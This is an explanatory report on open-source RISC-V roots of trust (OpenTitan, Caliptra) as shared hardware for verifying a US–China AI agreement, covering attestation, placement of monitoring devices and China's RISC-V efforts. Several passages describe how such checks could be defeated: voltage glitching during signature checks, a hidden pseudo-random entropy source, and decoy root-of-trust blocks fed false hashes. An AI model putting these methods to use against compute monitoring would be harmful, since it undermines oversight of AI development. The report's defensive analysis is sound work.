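# Open-source RISC-V roots of trust as shared verification hardware for the United States and China

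## What a root of trust does, and why two rival states might want the same one

A root of trust is a small security chip, or a block inside a larger chip, that a computer relies on before anything else. It checks the software that starts the computer and holds secret keys for signing statements about that software. Phones, laptops and servers already contain roots of trust, mostly to defend against thieves and malware. Over the past few years, researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence have considered using them to make a monitoring device in one country believable to the government of another.

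The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most proposals for checking a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI development concentrate on what those chips are doing. The checking equipment would also run on chips, and each government would have to decide whose chips it accepts. One candidate is a root of trust with a published design, which both countries could manufacture and audit. OpenTitan, an existing open-source root of trust, could provide some of the material. It builds on RISC-V, a royalty-free processor standard in which China has invested.

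### Secure boot and attestation

Software can check other software, but the checking software also has to be checked, and this chain has to end somewhere. In most machines it ends at a short program in read-only memory, which the factory writes into the silicon and nobody can later change. So when researchers find a flaw in such a program, as they have in Apple's, no update can repair it.

Secure boot starts from this program and relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can confirm it. When the power comes on, the read-only program hashes the next piece of software, usually firmware (the low-level code that runs the device), and confirms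 that an approved party signed it. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way; otherwise the machine does not start. The approved party is normally the hardware vendor, according to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). This becomes a problem when the vendor is based in a rival state. Secure boot can also be attacked physically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common attack, in which the attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the instant of the signature check, so that a bad signature passes.

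Attestation carries the result of these checks to somebody far away. Suppose the two countries have agreed on a ceiling for training runs, and a logging device sits on the network cables of a data centre in China. The Chinese operator is the prover, the party that has to show its compliance. An American agency is the verifier. (In an American data centre the roles reverse.) The exchange might go like this:

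1. While starting up, the device hashes each piece of its own software and folds each result into a running value: new value = hash(old value, next piece of software). The final value therefore depends on every piece and on their order.
2. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
3. The device signs the final value, the random number and a summary of its log with its private key, and returns the lot.
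4. The verifier confirms the signature with the public key it has on file for that device. It confirms that the random number is its own, which rules out the replay of an old report, and it compares the final value with a reference value worked out from the software that both sides approved.

At the end, the verifier knows only that something holding that private key signed that value today. Whether the signature proves anything more depends on the hardware, because a prover that has extracted the key can sign any value on an ordinary computer. Baker and colleagues add that firmware in effect reports on itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own alterations. They suggest that the only remedy may be to open a sample of chips and use a microscope to read the memory that holds the first-stage code.

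AI chips on sale today can already do a version of this. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security explains that processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can take a fingerprint of a program and sign it, if the user wants to prove what ran. In the same interview, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says he thinks these features could support a workable verification regime, but an extremely brittle one that anyone willing to tamper with the chips could break. Past security failures support his view. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's root-of-trust and confidential-computing products. The count partly reflects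 how hard people looked, but a state would look harder and have more resources.

### An open instruction set is not an open chip

It is easy to hear "RISC-V is open" and conclude that a RISC-V chip is safe to trust. Several steps lie between the two.

RISC-V is an instruction set, a document that lists the commands a processor obeys and specifies what each one must do. Anyone may build a processor to it without paying a royalty or publishing the design. Petrie and Aarne write that Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores on each of its graphics processors, and that some of them power a management processor with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The designs of such on-chip processors are generally proprietary, so a Chinese engineer who knew the RISC-V manual thoroughly would still not know whether those cores contain a backdoor.

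A processor core, the circuit that carries out the instructions, can be open in a stronger sense if anyone can read its source code, known as RTL (register-transfer level). A root of trust also needs storage for keys, circuits for cryptography and a source of random numbers. If the random numbers are predictable, an attacker can guess the keys even if the core has no flaws. An open chip design would publish the designs of those parts as well.

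Publishing a complete open design doesn't prove that a chip matches it. Software turns the source code into logic gates and then into a geometric layout, and a factory turns the layout into silicon. Somebody could alter the chip at any of these stages without changing the published code. Baker and colleagues treat disclosing a design, confirming that the physical chip matches it, and searching the disclosed design for flaws as separate tasks with separate tools. They class confirming the match as challenging for hardware, since it means photographing sampled chips layer by layer or overseeing the factory. They also mention that a chip could carry a genuine open root of trust as a decoy that isn't functionally part of the rest of the chip, which reading the design would not reveal.

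### Where the chip would sit

Verification features built into the AI chip itself have direct access to the code and data, which an outside device has to infer. Baker and colleagues regard the AI chip as the hardest place to secure, because the same silicon has to both run the workload fast and police it well, and commercial pressure favours speed. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $120 billion, and Fist now estimates the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million. Adding the features would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fist estimates at least two years, but he assumes a finished design on the first day.

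A second option is to put the verification hardware beside the AI chip. The simplest device is a network tap, which logs a random sample of the data passing between servers so that analysts can compare it with what the operator declared. A more ambitious one is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the design. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, reads what goes in and out, and signs claims such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing the exact number. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes their keys if anyone breaks in. Optionally, it also blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee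 processor can enforce rules as well as report on them, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. For hardware already in service, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card or using a spare expansion slot.

The last option is a separate trusted cluster, a small set of computers on which the verifier re-runs random segments of a declared training run and checks whether the results match. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the prover controls the building around them and limits what information leaves. These placements can work together, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that combines on-chip mechanisms, outside measurements of power and network traffic, and on-site inspectors.

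A shared root of trust matters less in a trusted cluster, where the verifier can buy from suppliers it already trusts and physical containment protects the prover. Baker and colleagues judge that the need is greatest where the prover operates hardware from an untrusted supplier. This describes the on-chip case. It can also describe a tap or a guarantee processor, depending on who makes it, and the two sides have opposing preferences about who that should be.

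### What each side is afraid of

The verifier fears false reports. The device may be made in a factory on the prover's territory, and it then stays in the prover's building, where the prover has months to extract a key or swap a component unobserved. If the design contained a hidden flaw that the prover could exploit, the prover would not need to do either.

The prover worries about what else the device might do. A tap on the cables between AI chips can see model weights and training data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions such devices could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest keeping the devices off the internet, so that a device cannot easily send secrets out and the verifier cannot easily signal thousands of them at once. Sabotage is a greater concern with flexHEGs because they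 are designed to be able to stop the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor block the chip if it misses a regular firmware update, every three months for example, so anyone able to withhold the update could idle a data centre. They do keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the processor, though, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Some of this fear is avoidable. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that reveals tampering sufficient for checking what has already happened. Disabling the chip becomes necessary only when a state wants to bind its future conduct. A shared chip that can observe and sign but cannot stop anything should therefore be much easier for a prover to accept.

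Distrust over which country makes the chip is harder to remove by design. If the verifier's own industry makes it, the verifier can trust it but the prover has every reason to suspect it, and the reverse is true if the prover's industry makes it. A neutral maker would help, but Petrie and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all the major powers would trust with such authority, and they offer the flexHEG as a substitute for one. This explains the interest in a design that nobody in particular owns and that both sides can take apart.

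### Who has proposed an open design

Petrie and colleagues go furthest, arguing that flexHEG devices would have to be fully open source and auditable for all parties to trust them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, argues that commercial security chips are a poor starting point for such a design because their makers plan for weaker attackers and rush to market. It says components from non-profit open-source projects would largely avoid those problems, and names OpenTitan, Caliptra (an open root-of-trust block for data-centre chips) and seL4 (a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness) as promising examples that governments might even use directly.

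Aarne and Petrie endorse this in passing, but caution that somebody could have planted a subtle weakness at the design stage that later readers would miss. They cite long-running speculation that the US National Security Agency did this to two American encryption standards. A detailed international review, in which the designers justify every choice, might resolve the concern. Sufficiently suspicious states might still insist on jointly designing a new chip from scratch, or on pairing two chips, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie expect existing designs to serve better for the processor's logic than for the enclosure, because physical defences are much harder to verify formally.

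Baker and colleagues are more cautious about feasibility and more specific about the device. They list measures that states "could" take, including designs that are the same for all parties, as simple as possible, mutually vetted, open-source and perhaps jointly developed, but say that such measures would be challenging. Their table of unsolved research problems includes highly vetted open-source hardware for secure boot, so as of 2025 they did not think a suitable design was ready to use.

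Chip designs may not need to be published to the whole world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) invites readers to imagine a deal between the United States and China, in which a small group of experts from each country examines chip designs in private and tests a few finished chips picked at random. That would protect trade secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the experts. Egan argues for wider scrutiny because, when only the interested parties have tested something, a dispute becomes one government's word against another's, and outside experts with less at stake are harder to dismiss.

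None of these works sets out a plan for the United States and China to build a shared RISC-V root of trust. Such a plan has to be pieced together from them, and it would work only if the chip met five conditions.

1. Both sides can read the design. This covers every part that bears on security, along with the reasons for the choices in it.
2. Both sides can manufacture it. A state that can only buy the chip from its rival's factory is back with an untrusted supplier, whatever the source code looks like. (A single factory under joint watch might be a way round this.)
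3. Either side can check finished chips against the design without relying on the maker's word.
4. Neither side controls it alone. Whoever holds the only key for signing firmware can change what every device does after the inspectors have gone home.
5. Engineers from both countries can lawfully work on it together. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a project whose American members need a licence to answer a Chinese colleague's question would struggle to satisfy the other four.

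## What OpenTitan and Caliptra publish, and what they leave out

OpenTitan began in 2018, when Google, the non-profit company lowRISC and several partners set out to build a security chip that outsiders could inspect. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that since 2009 Google had shipped devices with roots of trust bought from vendors that gave it little or no access to the source code. A government relying on a rival's monitoring chip would be in much the same position, with more at stake.

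OpenTitan produced the first open-source root of trust to reach mass production. The chip largely meets the first condition for a shared design, which is that both sides can read everything in it that affects security. But there are serious exceptions, including the circuit that generates its random numbers and the sensors that detect tampering.

### Inside Earl Grey

Earl Grey, OpenTitan's stand-alone chip, is a very small computer. The datasheet lists a 32-bit RISC-V processor core named Ibex that runs at 100 MHz, 128 kilobytes of working memory, and one megabyte of flash memory for software.

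Many of Earl Grey's features are meant to hinder an attacker who has physical access to the chip. To counter the voltage attack described earlier, the main clock is deliberately irregular and the Ibex core can insert dummy instructions into a program, which makes it hard to predict when the signature check will happen. The chip also contains a second copy of the core that runs the same program in step with the first, and a mismatch between the two indicates an error.

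Several other blocks surround the processor:

- The boot ROM holds 32 kilobytes of start-up code, the unchangeable program with which secure boot begins.
- One-time-programmable (OTP) memory works like a bank of 16,384 fuses, each of which the maker can set once. It keeps settings and secrets that can differ from chip to chip.
- The life-cycle controller records whether the chip is in testing, development or production, or back with its maker for fault analysis. The boot code consults that record when it decides which signing keys to accept.
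- The key manager derives secret keys in hardware. Software can direct the steps but cannot read the root key.
- The entropy source supplies random bits from a noise circuit. Digital circuits test the bits for faults and pass them to a generator that serves the rest of the chip.
- The cryptographic blocks handle encryption (AES), hashing (SHA-2 and SHA-3) and the arithmetic on very large numbers that digital signatures need.
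- The alert handler collects alarms from the other blocks. OpenTitan's chip specification gives software the first chance to respond. If the software doesn't react, perhaps because the processor is itself under attack, the alert handler responds in hardware.

### From power-on to the owner's software

Two parties have authority over what the chip runs. The "silicon creator" sets up the chip at manufacture and remains its creator for life. The "silicon owner" controls the chip in use, and ownership can pass from one party to another. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, a draft specification, divides the start-up between them roughly as follows:

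1. When power arrives, analogue circuits start the clocks and release the chip from reset. The hardware allows only the code in the boot ROM to run. That code loads the settings of the analogue circuits from OTP memory.
2. The ROM code looks in flash memory for the next program, ROM_EXT, which the creator can update. There are two slots, and the ROM code tries the newer version first. It looks up which of the creator's public keys should fit the signature. The key has to be one of those fixed in the ROM, and it has to suit the chip's life-cycle state, so a key for test chips won't start a production chip.
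3. The ROM code hashes ROM_EXT together with selected facts about the chip, such as its identity number, and checks the signature against the result. If the signature is valid, ROM_EXT runs.
4. ROM_EXT checks the owner's first program, BL0, in the same way, but with the owner's public key.
5. ROM_EXT then steps the key manager through a series of states. The first mixes secrets that the creator loaded at manufacture with information about the device, its condition and ROM_EXT itself. From the resulting root key the chip derives the identity key that it uses for attestation. The next state adds the owner's secrets and some of BL0's configuration, and leads to the owner's keys.
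6. ROM_EXT locks the creator's regions of memory against changes and starts BL0. The creator's keys are then out of reach until the next reset.

The fifth step eases a problem from the previous section, that firmware in effect reports on itself. A modified ROM_EXT leads to a different root key and so a different identity key. Even a modified version signed by the creator could not produce the attestation key of the version the two governments had approved, so a verifier would see an unknown key. This assumes that the ROM and the key manager in the silicon match the published ones.

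In the third step, the signature can cover the chip's identity number, so the creator can sign a version of ROM_EXT that runs on only one chip. This is useful for repairs, but it would also be useful for spying on one data centre. Reading the public firmware would not reveal that such a version existed, but a verifier who tracks each chip's keys should be able to detect it from the change of key.

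The draft is also out of date. It describes RSA signatures with 3,072-bit keys, but Google reports that the production chip also supports secure boot with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Auditors would therefore need the exact code that went into the chip.

### What anyone can download

Google lists the open material as RTL, verification code (the tests that engineers run on the design before manufacture), integration guidelines and reference firmware. OpenTitan reports more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language its engineers use for both the hardware and many of the tests. The project runs more than 40,000 tests at a time, several nights a week, and publishes the results on a live dashboard. Google says coverage, a measure of how much of the code and intended behaviour the tests exercise, is above 90%. An outside engineer can run the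 design in a simulator or on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, without buying an Earl Grey chip.

The licence, Apache 2.0, places few conditions on users. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company may modify the design, manufacture it and keep its own additions secret. This appeals to chip companies but complicates verification, because a chip "based on OpenTitan" may contain circuits that are not in the public repository. Two governments that shared the design would need to require that every change be disclosed publicly, or at least to each other.

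The source code is public, but only commercial members receive the advanced integration guides, checklists and documentation for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. A government outside the project could audit the source, but it would have to write some of the engineering guidance itself.

### What a finished chip adds

The repository alone is not enough to manufacture an Earl Grey chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists what else a designer needs: analogue blocks such as the entropy source and the sensors, the foundry's memory and power blocks, and vendor-specific software. These belong to chip vendors and foundries, and lowRISC describes them as typically commercial, closed-source or both.

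The list doesn't cover the process design kit, the layout or the masks. These are probably closed too, since foundries usually keep their process design kits confidential and a layout drawn with one reveals some of its contents. In *Open-Source Silicon*, Dominic Rizzo, a founder of OpenTitan who now runs the security company zeroRISC, similarly says that going from project to product adds "analog, foundry, backend". The backend is the work of turning logic into a layout, and he suggests that the lack of open-source software for it may be the highest barrier to open silicon.

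| Part of the finished chip | What is public | What is closed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, key manager, cryptographic blocks, alert handler | RTL, tests and documentation | Any changes the manufacturer keeps private | OpenTitan; Google |
| Software | Reference boot code and firmware | Vendor-specific software | Google; lowRISC |
| Entropy source | Digital wrapper and health checks | The noise circuit | OpenTitan; lowRISC |
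| Clocks, regulators, tamper sensors | Description of the connections | The circuits | OpenTitan; lowRISC |
| Memories | Controllers | The foundry's memory blocks (hard macros) | lowRISC |
| Process design kit, final layout, masks | Nothing | Everything | Inference |
| Secrets from provisioning | The method for deriving keys from them | The values | OpenTitan |

Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the values set during provisioning were public, anyone could imitate the chip. Keeping the analogue parts secret is more troubling, because the open parts depend on them.

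According to the chip specification, the noise circuit used to generate random numbers depends on the manufacturing process, so the FPGA version cannot include a real one. The project substitutes something close to a pseudo-random sequence, which looks random but follows a formula, and leaves the software interface unchanged. A dishonest manufacturer could make the same substitution in silicon. The published health checks look for statistical faults such as a stuck bit, and a well-made pseudo-random sequence would pass because it has none. Anyone who knew the formula and its starting value could then predict the keys that the chip generated from it.

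The tamper sensors raise a similar problem. They sit in a closed block with the clocks, the voltage regulators and the noise circuit. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chip, controls whether most of the countermeasures in that block are on. The specification also recommends that OTP memory define how the boot code responds to a sensor alarm, with options ranging from halting the chip to ignoring the alarm. Two chips with identical published code could therefore respond quite differently to the same attack, so an inspector would have to know the OTP settings as well as the source code.

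A shared chip is still possible. The two sides could commission and publish their own noise circuit and sensors, or add random numbers from a second source that each of them trusts. But they would have to repeat some of the analogue work for every manufacturing process, and the foundry would still have to agree to open its memory blocks.

### From source code to Chromebooks

The engineers froze Earl Grey's RTL in June 2023, and the finished layout went to the factory that November, a step called tapeout. OpenTitan's timeline dates the first validated chips to February 2024. Nuvoton began fabricating the production version in February 2025, and in March 2026 Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale.

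The project took more than seven years to go from launch to a commercial product, including almost three years after the RTL was complete. Governments that insisted on a new joint design would probably have to plan for a similar timeline, even without political delays. Rizzo puts the cost of each tapeout in the tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of an AI data centre but makes mistakes in the silicon expensive to correct.

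Google's schedule has slipped. In February 2025, Google expected Chromebooks with the chip later that year and data-centre use shortly afterwards, but in March 2026 it was still preparing the data-centre version for later in 2026. lowRISC now writes that several Google "products and services" use Nuvoton's chips, but it doesn't mention data centres, so this doesn't confirm that the data-centre deployment has taken place.

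The chips are also hard to buy. Google says the open design lets users either buy the chip from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves, but lowRISC cautions that Nuvoton's chips are not on the open market. Ran Klier, a product director at Nuvoton, told The Stack that general sales would need much more attention to services and support, and called OpenTitan a long-term product. A government that wanted samples today could join the project and request them, or buy Chromebooks and remove the chips.

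OpenTitan also has a version named Darjeeling for use inside larger chips. Rivos, an American company that designs RISC-V chips for AI work, adapted it to sit on the same piece of silicon as its server processor. In October 2025 Rivos announced that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. lowRISC says this chip is not on the open market either.

Flash memory is one reason the versions differ. Earl Grey's boot sequence depends on flash, but OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* warns that the most advanced manufacturing processes may not offer on-chip flash. A second-generation Earl Grey, now in development, has a controller for resistive memory, which, like flash, keeps its contents without power. The new chip's key manager also uses a secret seed from the owner to build the attestation keys, so the creator would no longer be the only source of the secrets behind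 them.

### Caliptra, a block inside other companies' chips

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra to give vendors a common root of trust to build into their chips. Cloud companies buy processors, graphics chips and storage drives from many vendors, each of which had its own root of trust. The first version appeared in February 2024. The project's specification, RTL and firmware are all open under the same licence as OpenTitan, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project.

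Like Earl Grey, Caliptra uses a RISC-V core (VeeR, from a separate open project). Google reports that engineers are adapting some of OpenTitan's blocks for it. Caliptra also leaves out similar parts, so the company that builds it into a chip has to supply the memory, the fuses and the noise source. An Earl Grey chip is mostly OpenTitan, whereas Caliptra may be a small part of a large processor whose maker publishes nothing else.

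There is little evidence that Caliptra is already in the AI chips that an agreement would cover. After the project's announcement in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, based on conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require such a block in every processor, network and storage chip in their data centres. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that cloud providers are increasingly adopting it. The chip company Axiado says that its server security processor contains Caliptra, but this processor is not an AI accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance presentation doesn't name any product.

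Engineers from AI chip companies are working on Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia for Caliptra-related sessions at an October 2026 conference. But a company can help write a specification without using the block in any particular accelerator, and none of these sources confirms that any AI accelerator contains it.

### How an open block can be a decoy

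Even a confirmed Caliptra block would not settle the matter. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust might not be functionally part of the chip around it, and Caliptra's ordinary startup shows how this could happen. The larger chip has its own root of trust, which starts at the same time as Caliptra, measures the firmware, and sends the results to Caliptra to record for attestation.

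Suppose the manufacturer's root of trust loads modified firmware but sends Caliptra the hash of the approved version. Caliptra then signs a statement containing the approved hash. The statement is false despite its genuine signature. Caliptra has worked as its published source code specifies, so auditors could read all of that code without finding a fault.

To rule this out, they would have to establish that Caliptra controls the start-up. The other processors must stay off until Caliptra has checked their firmware, and Caliptra must read that firmware from the place where those processors will run it. Nothing else, including a debugging port, may alter it afterwards. These conditions depend on wiring outside the open block. Newer versions of Caliptra help somewhat because they include a second small processor and load the manufacturer's own start-up firmware onto it, but the manufacturer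 still decides what that processor is connected to.

This is a severe difficulty for an AI chip. On an Nvidia chip, an auditor would have to rule out a bypass through any of the built-in RISC-V cores described earlier. Nvidia would therefore have to reveal much of its most valuable design to inspectors who might include Chinese engineers. Baker and colleagues consider getting vetted security designs into leading AI chips an open problem in itself. The decoy problem also makes it harder to confirm that a finished chip matches its source code, because a scan of only the Caliptra block would miss a bypass elsewhere.

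A stand-alone chip makes the check easier. Earl Grey connects to the rest of a machine through pins and tracks on a circuit board, which inspectors can trace. It can also sit between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's firmware, so that the processor loads its firmware through Earl Grey. Someone could still hide a second memory chip elsewhere on the board, but finding it should be much easier than finding an extra circuit among billions of transistors.

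The problem remains in a purpose-built device such as a network tap. A fast link in an AI data centre might carry 400 gigabits per second, or 500 bytes for every tick of Earl Grey's 100 MHz clock. Earl Grey could not process data that fast, so the tap would need a larger processor beside it, and inspectors would have to confirm that Earl Grey controlled what that processor ran. The two governments could at least make the larger processor's design open too, since this would not reveal the design of anyone's commercial AI chip.

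### Who takes part

Google lists its OpenTitan partners as Nuvoton, ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, lowRISC, Rivos, Seagate, Western Digital, Winbond and zeroRISC, along with independent contributors. Nuvoton and Winbond are Taiwanese, the other organisations are American or European, and none is from mainland China.

This doesn't prevent Chinese engineers from using the design. OpenTitan makes it available to everyone, including non-members, and academic institutions can join its working groups for free. The project now has more than 300 individual contributors, who could come from anywhere. But no Chinese institution is recorded as having taken part in the decisions that shaped Earl Grey, and a Chinese auditor would have to work out the reasons for many of them from the documentation.

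Chinese companies have a small presence around Caliptra. ABI Research lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, and VeriSilicon, which is headquartered in Shanghai, among the core members of the CHIPS Alliance. Membership of the alliance does not mean they work on Caliptra. The project's four American founders make the major technical decisions, though the project says anyone may attend its meetings and contribute after signing a licensing agreement.

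### A German chip from the same source code

Outsiders can build their own chips from the published design, as three institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's publicly supported applied research organisation, have done. Fraunhofer IIS's *»Made in Germany« Security Chip Serves as a Root of Trust* introduces the RISC-V Secure Element (2026), which the institutes based on OpenTitan. GlobalFoundries manufactured it in Dresden on a 22-nanometre process, well behind the processes used for leading AI chips. It can be used as a stand-alone chip or as a block in a larger one.

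Fraunhofer IIS led the architecture and implementation. Fraunhofer AISEC built hardware to speed up quantum-resistant signatures and encryption, and will test the chip against physical attacks in its own laboratory. Fraunhofer EMFT is examining the finished silicon under microscopes. Public research institutes in one country can therefore cover the design, the security testing and much of the inspection.

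The institutes also say they can have small and medium quantities made economically, which large chip companies often can't. That kind of production would suit a verification agreement, which might need thousands or tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than a phone maker would order.

The German chip is weaker evidence that a state can do all this alone. GlobalFoundries is an American company, although the factory is in Germany, and the institutes would have needed memory and analogue blocks suited to its process. AISEC was also already OpenTitan's partner for security testing, so the team had some familiarity with the source code. A Chinese institute could download the same files, but it would have to find or design the missing blocks for a factory in China and learn the design without having worked on the project.

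## What China has built on RISC-V

China has put a great deal of money and many engineers into RISC-V, mostly to make fast processors for servers, cars and connected devices. A shared root of trust instead needs a small, slow chip that can resist a skilled attacker who has it in a laboratory. There is little public evidence that anyone in China has published such a design. China's work on RISC-V still matters to a shared chip because it has trained people who could audit and build one, and has given RISC-V official backing in Beijing.

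### XiangShan and XuanTie

XiangShan is an open processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public research body. The academy presented the current version in Beijing on 26 March 2026, with an operating system named openRuyi. The open material covers the processor core, the network that links cores inside a chip, and the development tools, according to *「香山＋如意」亮相 中國發布RISC-V重大成果 晶片自主再突破*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

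The XiangShan core scores 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, an established speed test, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026). Bao Yungang, who helps run the institute behind it, called it the most powerful open-source RISC-V processor in the world. An earlier study by Chongqing's industry commission (重庆市经济和信息化委员会) credited XiangShan with 15 points in ordinary conditions and 17.3 at its peak. It is hard to tell how much of an advance the new score represents, because the academy doesn't specify which kind of figure it is.

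Companies are turning XiangShan into products. Xinhua's *China unveils major RISC-V achievements, opens new path for open-source chip industry* (2026) names ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent among the academy's partners and reports that several firms have developed chips based on the design. One such product is the V100, a server processor from the Chinese company SpacemiT. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* lists six XiangShan cores in it and 40 of SpacemiT's own.

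XuanTie is a family of RISC-V cores that Alibaba sells to other chip designers. Its newest flagship, the C950, is meant for cloud and AI computing and came out in the same week as the new XiangShan. *China's tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026), Design & Reuse's summary of an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, repeats a claim that the C950 is the most powerful core of its kind.

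Alibaba says customers have shipped more than six billion chips containing XuanTie cores (IT之家, *阿里达摩院玄铁 IP 芯片累计出货超 60 亿颗，安卓 17 正式支持 RISC-V*, 2026). The Chongqing study lists only 52.5 million RISC-V microprocessors for Alibaba's chip arm in 2023. The two counts probably cover different things, since a chip can use a XuanTie core for a minor task without being called a RISC-V processor. The study also calls for some caution because it includes Nuclei, one of China's main RISC-V suppliers, among European companies.

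### The national guidance that did not appear

In March 2025, Reuters reported that eight government bodies, including the internet regulator and the ministries for industry and for science, were drafting China's first national guidance on RISC-V (Pan and Goh, *Exclusive-China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say*). Two unnamed sources thought the guidance might come out that month. Shares in several Chinese chip designers jumped.

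No published text of this guidance has been found. Millennium Post's *RISC-V and China's Full Throttle* (August 2025) still described it as planned. The eight bodies may have dropped it, circulated it privately, or included its contents in broader plans.

RISC-V entered national policy soon afterwards, but only as a line in much longer documents. In September 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the market regulator released the *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025), which covers 2025 and 2026. In one sentence, which refers to no earlier guidance, they commit to speeding up the RISC-V industry through product research, standards, applications and international cooperation. Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry promises to promote "domestic goods for domestic use".

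The emphasis has since moved towards deploying products. At a conference in Wuhan in April 2026, vice-minister Xiong Jijun named faster industrial deployment of RISC-V as a priority for 2026–2030, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026). The five-year plan for electronics followed on 15 September. Its RISC-V clause covers research, development and industrialisation, as quoted in *新华解码|"十五五"如何推动电子信息制造业跃升* (周, 唐 and 李, 2026).

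The Chongqing study describes a one-billion-yuan RISC-V fund in Chengdu, a provincial grant of the same size for a research centre in Hangzhou, and a Beijing district that has opened ten areas of application to RISC-V companies. The city programmes it covers focus on cars, AI, factory equipment and household devices, and none centres on an open security chip.

### What a shared chip could use

Skilled people are the most useful thing China could bring. The academy reports a team of more than 600 researchers on hardware and 400 on software, and says its training programmes have drawn over 27,000 participants from more than 1,100 universities worldwide. Only some of those participants will be Chinese, and some may have done only a student project. But an audit of a shared chip might need just a few dozen specialists who can read a processor's source code, and China should be able to find that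 many.

Those engineers could also check an OpenTitan processor without relying on the project's own tests. Engineers commonly test a core by running the same program on it and on a software model of the instruction set, then comparing the results after each instruction. A Chinese team could write its own model from the public RISC-V specification and test Earl Grey's Ibex core against it. If the two disagreed, either the core or the model would be wrong, and both governments could examine the discrepancy. This would catch mistakes in the processor but not a weak noise circuit or a badly wired key store, which lie outside the instruction set.

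RISC-V also gives both sides a common set of software tools. Alibaba reports contributing 148 changes to GCC and 172 to LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions. If both governments built the chip's firmware with an agreed version of one compiler and the same settings, they could compare the results bit by bit. If they matched, each government would know that the firmware on the chip came from the source code it had read, as long as it trusted the compiler.

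RISC-V's shortage of software, the weakness that worries Chinese companies most, would matter much less to a root of trust. The Chongqing study counts more than 30,000 software packages for Intel-type and Arm processors in openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, and fewer than 3,000 for RISC-V. Jiang Yahan, an AI industry professional interviewed in Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026), warns that customers may refuse to switch if adapting their software costs too much. A root of trust runs a few small programs written for it, so it needs almost none of those packages.

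Political acceptability is harder to judge. Pan and Goh write that Chinese state entities and research institutes regard RISC-V as geopolitically neutral. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Shi Huikang, a deputy director in MIIT's electronics department, called RISC-V the first core chip technology that China has created alongside developers from the rest of the world, according to the Chinese trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2025). An American proposal based on RISC-V would therefore start from something Beijing already supports.

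But a neutral instruction set doesn't guarantee that officials will accept the chip. In May 2026 two Chinese state bodies that evaluate security and secrecy certified nine AI processors for government purchase. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that all nine are domestic designs and that each had to pass security tests. Evaluators like these would probably want to examine any chip that reported on Chinese data centres to a foreign government, and published source code would make their work easier. It is unknown whether they would treat a chip derived from a Google-led project as domestic, even if Chinese engineers had reworked it and a Chinese factory had made it. The two governments might have to write an exception into their agreement.

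### Fast processors and hardened chips

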